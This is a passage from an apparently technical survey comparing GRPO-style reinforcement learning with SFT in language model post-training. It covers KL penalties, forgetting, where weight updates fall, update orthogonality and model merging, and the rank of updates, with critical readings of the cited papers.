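This argument assumes that clipping keeps the ratios within their limits, but clipping doesn't guarantee this. Lian explains that clipping makes the objective flat beyond the limit, so nothing pulls the ratio back. Updates from other tokens can still push it further out. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the clip as a hard switch on each sample's gradient, whereas a KL penalty adjusts the gradient smoothly. When steps are very small, the ratios stay close to 1 and clipping rarely takes effect. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that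 clipping then doesn't change the training dynamics to leading order.

A penalty can also limit divergence from the snapshot that generated the current answers. This controls $K$ more directly than a penalty towards the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this kind of penalty with GRPO in experiments that train models from scratch, with a reward only at the end of each answer. Without the penalty, training collapsed and the error rate rose. These models had no pretrained abilities to preserve, so the penalty served to keep repeated updates on the same answers stable.

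On-policy sampling also limits how far training moves the policy, because the policy can learn only from answers it already gives with reasonable probability. Suppose it gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only A and C are correct. Discarding B and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 0.86 and C 0.14. The new policy's divergence from the old one is $-\log 0.7$, about 0.36. SFT on a dataset that always gives C could also produce a policy that is always correct, but the divergence would be $-\log 0.1$, about 2.3.

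Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this filtering gives the smallest possible $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ among all policies that are always correct, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. They also prove that on-policy training with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, without any explicit penalty. The second proof also assumes that each round fits the filtered answers almost exactly, and that the set of possible policies has a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack. Ordinary gradient steps can also favor A over C more than filtering does, because they raise the logit of a likely correct answer faster than that of an unlikely one. The theorem explains why on-policy training tends to stay close to its starting point, but it does not guarantee that a real language model reaches the closest always-correct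 policy.

### Divergence and forgetting in *RL's Razor*

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget when they learn a new task through SFT or through GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. At similar performance on the new task, GRPO had hardly affected the old abilities, while SFT had damaged them considerably. The learning rates overlapped ($10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for GRPO and $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ for SFT), so the much lower rates that reinforcement learning often uses can't fully explain the result.

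To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built an experiment small enough to run hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many policies could solve the task perfectly. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For this further training, they used GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1, and SFT with three ways of choosing among the correct labels.

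The divergence from the starting model, measured on the new digit task, predicted forgetting on the clothing task very well. Models trained with SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ | 0.93 |
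| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |

The size of the weight changes was a poor predictor of forgetting. Some models forgot little despite large changes, while others forgot a lot after small ones. Flat directions in weight space could help explain this, since moving far along one barely changes the outputs. The best predictor of forgetting is KL(starting model ‖ trained policy), but the convergence theorem uses KL(trained policy ‖ starting model), so the theory doesn't fully explain the result.

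Two further tests in the small network support the idea that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm. In the first test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, then used those labels for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with GRPO. In the second, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

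In the language models, the relation between divergence and forgetting was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The researchers attribute this to noise in their estimates. They also acknowledge having no mechanism to explain why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities.

### On-policy answers and negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT both in the source of its answers and in its use of wrong answers, which it makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these factors by training on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

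| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current policy and applies the SFT loss to the correct ones. It behaved much like GRPO, with less forgetting and a smaller divergence than SFT at the same accuracy. SimPO resembled SFT even though it also trains on wrong answers. Whether the answers came from the current policy therefore mattered more than whether the method also trained on wrong ones.

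1–0 Reinforce and SFT are the most informative pair for the question of signatures because they apply the same loss to correct answers from different sources. GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers, so they could differ from the policy's own in style and reasoning as well as in how recently they were generated. SimPO's wrong answers also came from an external model. The comparison does not include DPO, whose reference model might have kept the policy closer to its starting point than SimPO did.

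Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's representations much less than SFT did. They compared each trained model with the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs using CKNNA, a version of CKA that considers only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both models. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although the two trained models had similar accuracy on the new task. Since the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, an explicit penalty isn't necessary to preserve representations this well.

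This is better evidence about internal change than a count of unchanged weights, but it lacks scores for two of the four objectives, 1–0 Reinforce and SimPO. Without them, it can't show whether on-policy answers or some other feature of GRPO preserved the representations. It also doesn't show how much further a KL penalty would have raised the score.

### Later tests

Later studies have mostly measured forgetting in the models' behavior. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty directly by comparing GRPO with $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=0$ on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on general-knowledge questions, its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.5 points with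 SFT but did not fall with GRPO. REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm that does not estimate advantages, also caused no forgetting in that test.

Chen and colleagues then varied how recent the training answers were. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers before each pass through the data largely prevented it. The first result complicates Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation that training on familiar answers requires little change, because the starting model's own answers should be very familiar to it at first. Part of the forgetting came from SFT's high default learning rate of $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-5}$, the models forgot less but performed worse on the new task.

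A simple simulation suggests that the advantage of on-policy training depends on the starting model. Chen and colleagues represented old and new knowledge as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. When the starting policy had only one peak, on-policy training lost more of the old peak than SFT did (0.70 compared with 0.64). When the policy had two peaks, on-policy training moved one towards the new task and left the other largely intact, while SFT reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result: if the target includes the old behavior, and old and new behavior are well separated, on-policy updates with a KL term disturb the old behavior only by an exponentially small amount.

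The link between divergence and forgetting has not held in every test. Chen and colleagues report that it sometimes failed in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on two datasets. On one, larger divergence correlated with more forgetting, as *RL's Razor* predicts, but on the other the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was based on only six trained models, so this is weak evidence against the link.

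*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why the link between divergence and forgetting might not hold. Forgetting on an old task is provably bounded if the policy stays close to its earlier version on that task's inputs. A GRPO penalty measures divergence only on inputs from the new task, so it protects old abilities only when the new inputs are sufficiently similar to the old ones. *RL's Razor* also measured divergence only on new-task inputs, so its measurements have the same limitation.

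On-policy training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. On average, a problem's best success rate at any checkpoint was 28.2 points above its starting rate, but its rate at the end of training was 17.5 points below that best.

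They traced part of this loss to the order of the training data. They ran SFT on successful answers from GRPO runs, either in their original order or shuffled. For a Llama model trained on programming, the average loss from the best rate was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 points after shuffling. A controlled comparison of algorithms therefore needs to fix both the content and order of the answers.

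Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty reduced both the gains and the losses, and didn't reliably prevent collapse at learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and above. The penalty worked better on programming, where the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems it would ever solve in 64 attempts, than on mathematics, where it had more left to learn. A penalty towards the starting model can preserve abilities the model already had, but it doesn't directly protect those gained during training.

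## Where updates fall in the weight matrices

A KL penalty or a low learning rate can limit how far training moves the weights, but the weights can move the same distance in many directions. *The Path Not Taken*, by Zhu and colleagues, argues that the starting model largely determines where the changes fall. They claim that reinforcement learning avoids the directions in which a pretrained matrix acts most strongly, while SFT changes them. They report the same pattern for one DPO model and one SimPO model, so if they are right, it is not specific to GRPO. Several papers from 2026 support, revise or dispute parts of this account.

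### Principal directions and principal weights

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. Keeping only the $k$ parts with the largest singular values, called the principal directions, gives $W^{(k)}$, the closest rank-$k$ approximation to the original matrix.

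Principal weights are individual entries of the weight matrix. To find them, Zhu and colleagues compute $W^{(k)}$, rank its entries by absolute value, and select the weights at the top-ranked positions. They use these weights as a stand-in for high curvature, where a small change to the weights strongly affects the outputs. Liu and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that disturbing the principal weights sharply damages reasoning.

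Their theory has three steps. Each reinforcement learning step has a small KL divergence, the shape of the pretrained model then steers the step away from high-curvature directions, and bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes. For the steering, they rely on a classical theorem by Wedin:

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the largest angle by which the top $k$ directions rotate, and $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. If $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is 0.05 and the gap between the two singular values is 0.5, the rotation is at most about 5.7 degrees. The theorem holds for updates from any algorithm. It explains why small updates leave the principal directions almost in place, but not why an update would point away from them.

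### Rotation and drift

Zhu and colleagues measured the rotation of the top directions and the drift of the singular values, $\|\sigma(W_+)-\sigma(W_0)\|/\|\sigma(W_0)\|$, where $\sigma(W)$ lists all singular values of $W$. A 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere illustrates the difference. Adding 0.1 to both zeros rotates the top direction by about 2.9 degrees but hardly changes the singular values, which become 3.005 and 0.995. Adding 0.1 to the 3 instead raises the larger singular value to 3.1 and causes no rotation.

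They examined three cases:

- Qwen3-8B-Base after SFT and then reinforcement learning
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning
- Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT and reinforcement learning in separate runs that reached similar mathematical performance

Reinforcement learning rotated the top directions only slightly and left the singular values nearly identical. SFT caused much larger rotations and more drift.

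Much of this contrast may come from the size of the updates. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) measured 12 chains of public models, each with a starting model and one or more models trained from it. One chain contains the same 8-billion-parameter pair. For each training stage, the table gives the size of the update relative to the weights before that stage, and the largest change in any singular value as a share of the largest singular value, averaged over matrices.

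| Training stage | Relative size of update | Largest singular value change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.290 | 8.63% |
| Reinforcement learning after that SFT | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.006 | 0.04% |
| RAFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.005 | 0.02% |
| PPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | 0.01% |

On Qwen3-8B, the SFT update was 145 times as large as the reinforcement learning update. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, a light SFT run changed the weights about as much as RAFT, which trains on the model's own correct answers. Both changed the singular values by similarly tiny amounts, so SFT does not always distort them. These figures don't measure rotation.

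The 14-billion-parameter pair should be a better control, because both runs used the same problems. Qi and colleagues found that its two updates were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and concluded that the algorithm has almost no effect on an update's direction when data and computation match. However, they measured both updates relative to Qwen3-14B, a finished chat model, whereas Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) trained the pair from Qwen3-14B-Base.

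This mismatch alone can produce the similarity. Suppose the true updates have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the two possible starting models are 10 apart in a third perpendicular direction. If both updates are measured from the wrong starting model, they share a component of length 10, and their cosine similarity is $100/101$, about 0.99. The reported sizes fit this explanation. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had moved the weights by 8% of their norm, while Zhu and colleagues, measuring from the base model, found 68.3% of the weights unchanged. The 0.98 is therefore not good evidence that SFT and GRPO produce the same update. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* compared several losses on matched data and found that the leading directions of SFT and DPO updates differed considerably.

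### Do updates avoid principal weights?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether training avoided principal weights by calculating what share of the changed weights were principal. If half of all weights are principal but only 40% of the changed ones are, training has changed principal weights less often than chance predicts. In the reinforcement learning models, the share was below chance in layer after layer. The changed weights included more small weights than expected, and the overlap between changed and principal weights fell further when they excluded principal weights that were also small.

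Rounding could produce the same result. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large bfloat16 weight must move further before its stored value changes. Excluding the small principal weights leaves those whose stored values are hardest to change, so the overlap should fall even if training moved every weight equally far. Repeating the count with 32-bit weights, and comparing principal weights only with other weights of the same size, would distinguish between the two explanations.

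The measure is also of little use for studying SFT. After SFT, over 99% of the weights in Qwen3-8B had changed, so the share of principal weights among them had to be close to chance. Zhu and colleagues base their claim that SFT targets principal weights on methods that deliberately train these weights or directions and work well with SFT. The success of these methods doesn't establish that ordinary SFT favors the same weights.

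### Agreement between five runs

If the starting model determines where updates fall, separate runs from one model should change similar weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, programming or mixed data. Four used GRPO and one used REINFORCE++, another on-policy algorithm. They measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one.

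In the thirteenth layer, this overlap averaged 0.580 for the query matrix, compared with 0.430 expected by chance. For the other six matrices, it ranged from 0.552 to 0.597, compared with 0.373 to 0.467 by chance. If two runs each changed a random 60% of a matrix, their overlap would be about 0.43, and about 60% of the weights changed in one run would also change in the other. With an overlap of 0.58, that share rises to about 73%.

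The changes formed stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output matrix. In a separate run, the pattern was visible by step 240 and remained at step 1,200, although more weights had changed by then. Llama and Mistral models trained with reinforcement learning had similar stripes.

Small weights change more easily in every run, so the updates from two runs can easily overlap more than chance would predict. The same caveat applies to the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found between DPO and PRIME. The comparison here also includes no SFT or DPO run, though the overlap between DPO and PRIME suggests that the agreement extends beyond on-policy algorithms.

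### Rotating a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues then changed the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its outputs. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix, mixes the results across positions, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. They rotated every value vector by a matrix $R$ and adjusted the output matrix to undo the rotation, which works because $RR^{\top}=I$. They also reordered the heads, which doesn't affect the output either.

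Researchers rotated and reordered the attention heads in layer 20, and only rotated them in layer 25. After training, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two modified layers but stayed high in all the others.

This result suggests that the starting weights are the cause, because the architecture, data and function stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that training avoids principal directions. Rotation preserves every singular value, and the principal directions turn with the matrix, so the structure that supposedly guides the update is still there. Reordering the heads also moves their gradients, so even an identical update would land in new positions. A stricter test would undo the rotation and reordering in the trained model before comparing positions. If the overlap returned, that would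 mean the update had changed the same internal features in their new positions.

### Training only some of the weights

Training only the principal weights directly tests whether they matter. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO, updating only selected weights. They chose these weights using only the starting model, without a previous training run. The scores are averages over four math tests.

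| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores and moved the policy away from the starting model most slowly. The non-principal half had an advantage of about 1.5 points at both times, which is modest for single scores without a range over seeds. However, training a random 74% of the weights did worse than training the selected 74%. This makes the result more convincing, since the choice of weights seems to matter as well as their number.

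The experiment still doesn't separate principal weights from large ones. Adam changes large and small weights by similar absolute amounts, so large weights change less relative to their size. This simpler explanation also fits the finding that training only the small weights worked nearly as well as full training.

### Forcing updates into principal directions

The starting values of LoRA's thin matrices influence where the update goes, so LoRA can be used to test different update directions. The PiSSA variant builds these matrices from the top singular directions of the weight matrix, scaled by the square roots of their singular values. Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in reinforcement learning and often collapsed at higher learning rates. They saw this as evidence that these directions are unsuitable for reinforcement learning.

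A later paper, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), also found that PiSSA collapsed, but so did MiLoRA. MiLoRA starts from the directions with the smallest singular values, so it should suit reinforcement learning if Zhu and colleagues are right. The paper attributes its collapse to starting with almost no bias towards these directions, which lets the gradient pull it back to the principal ones. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning naturally avoids the principal directions.

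Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, separated the directions from the scaling. Hanqing Zhu, the first author of *The Path Not Taken*, is a coauthor. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and averaged its accuracy on five mathematical tests:

| LoRA's starting directions | Scaled by singular values? | Average accuracy |
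|---|---|---|
| Random (ordinary LoRA) | no | 62.4% |
| Top (PiSSA) | yes | 4.6% |
| Top | no | 65.0% |
| Bottom (MiLoRA) | yes | 51.7% |
| Bottom | no | 63.8% |

Training in the top directions gave both the best and the worst result, so PiSSA's failure does not show that reinforcement learning can't use them. Scaling by large singular values makes the first steps much larger, which can push the policy too far. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning in the principal subspace is "not inherently harmful" but more fragile. The two top-direction runs differ in more than scaling, because PiSSA sets both the input and output directions at the start, whereas the successful variant sets only the input directions and leaves the output directions free. Zhang and colleagues also found that MiLoRA's updates stayed concentrated in the bottom directions, which contradicts the earlier explanation of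 its failure.

### The same pattern after DPO and SimPO

For the question of signatures, the most important result in *The Path Not Taken* is that two models trained without on-policy reinforcement learning showed the same pattern of changes as the GRPO models. Zhu and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO and after SimPO, both intended to improve how it follows instructions. In both cases, the top directions rotated only slightly, the singular values were almost unchanged, and the changed weights tended not to be principal.

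If this holds generally, the pattern can occur without on-policy answers or a reference model, since SimPO uses neither. The proposed theory would then be too narrow to explain it, because it derives the limit on each step from on-policy reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation might be that a low learning rate keeps the updates small.

Two models are very little evidence, especially as they share a starting model and a type of data. Qi and colleagues add three DPO models, from the Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. The largest singular value change was between 0.01% and 0.03% in all three, within the range they found for most PPO and GRPO models. They also compared successive stages of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, by measuring the share of each update that lies outside the directions the original matrix uses. It was 26.5% for SFT, 26.4% for DPO and 26.8% for reinforcement learning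 with verifiable rewards.

These three numbers probably reflect the shapes of the matrices. OLMo 2's attention matrices are square, so an update can't lie outside their directions. Its three MLP matrices are 4,096 by 11,008, so a random update to one would have about 63% of its squared size outside the matrix's directions. The average over all seven matrices would be 27%, almost exactly what Qi and colleagues measured. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish the three algorithms' updates from each other or from random noise.

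Qi and colleagues also tested whether the improvement depends on the part of an update that only rescales the original singular directions. When they removed that part, the model stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update in 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved mathematical performance. The exception was an SFT run on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, where the score fell by 20.3 points. Rescaling is therefore usually unnecessary after both SFT and reinforcement learning. In most stages it was such a small part of the update that removing a random part of the same size also did little harm.

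### Shared positions, unrelated directions

Agreement about which weights change does not mean agreement about how they change. Consider two updates to the same small matrix:

$$\Delta_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.001&0.001\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.001&-0.001\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both updates change exactly the top row, so their positions overlap completely. But the products of their corresponding entries are 0.000001 and −0.000001, which sum to zero, so the updates are orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of zero.

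Something similar happens in real models. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues compared a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models and a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, all trained with reinforcement learning. Within each pair, the cosine similarity between the two models' updates was close to zero in almost every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, 11.5% of all weights changed in both models, and about half of these (5.6% of all weights) changed in opposite directions.

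SFT updates are also nearly orthogonal to each other and to reinforcement learning updates. Excluding the mismeasured 14-billion-parameter pair, Qi and colleagues found similarities of 0.003 to 0.037 between reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, 0.022 between two SFT runs, and 0.009 to 0.146 between SFT and reinforcement learning. They calculated these after removing the rescaling part of each update and the part outside the original directions. All the similarities were above chance, so the updates had a little in common, but the type of training did not predict how much. When reinforcement learning started from an SFT model, its update was even closer to orthogonal to the preceding SFT update, and in six of 12 cases it slightly reversed that update.

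### Merging models with orthogonal updates

Wu and colleagues argue that orthogonal updates make it hard to merge models, or combine them without further training. The simplest method averages the weights, which gives $W_0+\tfrac12(\Delta_A+\Delta_B)$. The table shows the accuracy of two models and of their average on school math problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Models | GSM8K before | GSM8K merged | MATH before | MATH merged |
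|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
| 7B, SFT | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 58.6%, 67.2% | 55.6% | 52.8%, 67.5% | 47.3% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 60.1%, 76.6% | 70.1% | 40.8%, 57.2% | 45.3% |

The merged 7-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model did worse than the model both runs started from, which scored 86.0% and 71.5%. Averaging halves each update, which could explain losing some of the improvement but not falling below the starting model. Wu and colleagues believe that independent runs find different, fragile shortcuts through the network, which averaging disrupts.

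The evidence that orthogonality is to blame is weaker. Merging the smaller SFT models also reduced accuracy on MATH compared with the average of the two originals. When Wu and colleagues merged a mathematical model with a programming model, only about a tenth of the shared changes went in opposite directions, which suggests the updates were fairly well aligned. The merged model still solved 15.2% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 36.6% for the original programming model.

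The scores may also be unreliable. Wu and colleagues report 33.9% on MATH for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before further training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, measured 82% to 83% for the same model on a 500-problem subset. This gap suggests that Wu and colleagues' evaluation cut off long answers or failed to recognize correct ones, so some of the score drops after merging could come from changes in answer length or format.

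Zhu, Jin and colleagues interpret orthogonality as an advantage. They used LoRA to train this model on mathematics, science, logic and programming, with either GRPO or SFT. The similarity between updates for different tasks averaged about 0.00001 for GRPO and was at least about 0.1 in absolute value for SFT. When they trained on the tasks one after another, GRPO improved accuracy by an average of 24.9% relative to the starting model, while SFT reduced it by 23.1%. Merging the separate GRPO updates produced a model that performed as well as the single-task models.

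They explain the low similarity through GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero within each group. If $S_k$ is the log-probability gradient of answer $k$ and $\bar S$ is the group's average gradient, then

$$\sum_k \hat A_k S_k=\sum_k \hat A_k\,(S_k-\bar S)$$

In GRPO, anything that all answers in a group have in common, such as their format, cancels out. SFT keeps this common part, which may be similar across tasks. DPO also subtracts one answer's gradient from another's, so by the same argument its updates for different tasks should have low similarity, but the experiment included only GRPO and SFT. The SFT updates were about 250 times as large as the GRPO updates, and that alone could explain why they disrupted other tasks more.

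Other merging studies also disagree. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) found standard merging methods unsuitable for models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, use tools and handle long contexts. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found nearly orthogonal updates and little interference. Near-zero cosine similarity is compatible with both outcomes, because it compares the updates only as lists of numbers. Interference depends on how the updates act together on the same inputs, and even orthogonal updates can disrupt each other in a network with many nonlinear layers.

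## The size and rank of GRPO updates

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates but doesn't measure their sizes or how many directions each update uses. Researchers have described reinforcement learning updates as almost full-rank, as low-rank, and as so concentrated that a single direction reproduces the improvement. These descriptions can all be true of the same update, because researchers count directions differently and, in the single-direction experiments, enlarge that direction before testing it.

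### Three ways to count directions

The exact rank of an update is the number of its singular values above zero, however small they are. The stable rank compares all the squared singular values with the largest one:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_2^2}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The effective rank usually lies between the two. One version is $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which gives small singular values more influence than the stable rank does.

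A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has an exact rank of 100. Its squared singular values add up to $100+99=199$, and dividing that by the largest, $10^2$, gives a stable rank of 1.99. Its effective rank is $109^2/199$, or about 59.7. The table compares this matrix with two others.

| Singular values | Exact rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
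| one of 10, 99 of 1 | 100 | 59.7 | 1.99 |
| one of 10, 99 of 0.001 | 100 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Some papers calculate the effective rank from the entropy of the singular values instead, which gives about 88 for the matrix in the middle row. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

### Almost full exact rank

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the exact rank of the updates in four public models and averaged it over the weight matrices. The average was 99.8% of the highest possible rank for DPO (Tulu 3 8B), 99.5% for PRIME (Eurus-2 7B), 99.4% for GRPO (DeepSeekMath 7B) and 99.2% for KTO (Llama 3 8B). They concluded that reinforcement learning changes few weights, but these weights span almost the whole space in which each matrix can act.

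A high exact rank is weak evidence about how training works, because almost any irregular matrix has one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has full rank if its diagonal entries are all nonzero and the rest, 99.98% of the total, are zero. Rounding can also raise the rank. If training changed a matrix by a rank-one update, storing the result in bfloat16 would erase some of the changes and slightly alter the rest, so the difference between the stored matrices would usually have a high rank. Exact rank also doesn't distinguish the four algorithms, whose updates have ranks within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

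### Recovering the gain from one direction

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement from training remains when each matrix's update is reduced to a single direction. They kept only the part of each update with the largest singular value, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$, rescaled it to the length of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. The models had been trained with PPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO or RLOO (which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt), but not DPO. They report that one direction per matrix recovered an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning ability.

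The percentage probably overstates how much of the gain one direction recovers. Cai and colleagues calculate relative accuracy by dividing the one-direction model's accuracy by the fully trained model's, which includes what the starting model could already do. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the one-direction model reaches 79.3%, its relative accuracy is 99%, but it has recovered 19.3 of the 20 points, or about 97% of the gain. If the starting model had already scored 76%, reaching 79.3% would recover only about 83% of the gain.

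The rescaling matters more for the question of rank. The factor that restores the original length is

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sigma_1}=\sqrt{\text{stable rank}}$$

The enlargement factor is 1.41 for the example matrix. For an update with a stable rank of 60, it is 7.7, so the test model moves nearly eight times as far along the top direction as the trained model did. Cai and colleagues found the best performance at about 0.7 times the full length, which for this update would still be more than a fivefold enlargement. The experiment shows that moving the model far enough in one direction improves reasoning, but not that training moved it mainly in that direction.

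Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined all of the update's singular values and found one large value followed by a long, slowly declining tail. The tail held almost all of the update's squared size, and without rescaling, the top direction was too small to have much effect. This resolves most of the contradiction, because the update has one direction that stands out and is very useful for reasoning, but most of its size is in the other directions.

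Directions other than the top one may also help with reasoning. When Cai and colleagues tested directions one at a time, several others with large singular values also improved performance considerably. Removing only the top direction from a trained model would show whether the model's ability depends on that direction.

### What the single direction leaves out

Ye and colleagues found that the one-direction models usually did worse outside mathematics. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, replacing the full update with its rescaled top direction lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 86.5 to 83.4. It also lowered the SafetyBench score from 86.6 to 82.2 and the score for following instructions from 53.4 to 46.7. Ye and colleagues conclude that the remaining directions preserve the model's other abilities.

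Another explanation is that enlarging the top direction causes the damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3 on SafetyBench, its reasoning-trained version 77.4, and the one-direction version 73.2. The instruction-tuned model scored 78.3 without any of the update's smaller directions, so their absence alone can't explain why the one-direction version scored lower. The smaller directions may instead offset side effects of the top direction. Adding the top direction at its original size, with and without the smaller directions, would separate these possibilities.

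Ye and colleagues also removed the tail during training by replacing the accumulated update with its top direction every ten steps of GRPO. On a number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got clearly lower training rewards than with ordinary GRPO, but scored only slightly lower on test problems. This suggests that part of the ordinary update fits the training problems without helping on new ones.

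Cai and colleagues found that models trained with SFT or distillation needed many more directions to recover their gains than models trained with reinforcement learning. Their updates were also 10 to 100 times as large, so rescaling in the single-direction test put a much longer step into one direction, which could break a model regardless of the direction. A real difference in concentration is still plausible, because the top direction accounted for a larger share of the reinforcement learning updates even before rescaling.

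### Training with low-rank LoRA

Rank-one LoRA tests the related question of whether training can succeed when it is limited to one direction per matrix from the start. Ye and colleagues trained such adapters with GRPO and compared them with the top direction from full training. The cosine similarity was close to zero in every layer, so the two methods don't simply find the same direction. The output directions, along which the update changes the matrix's output, were more similar than the input directions, which determine what the update responds to.

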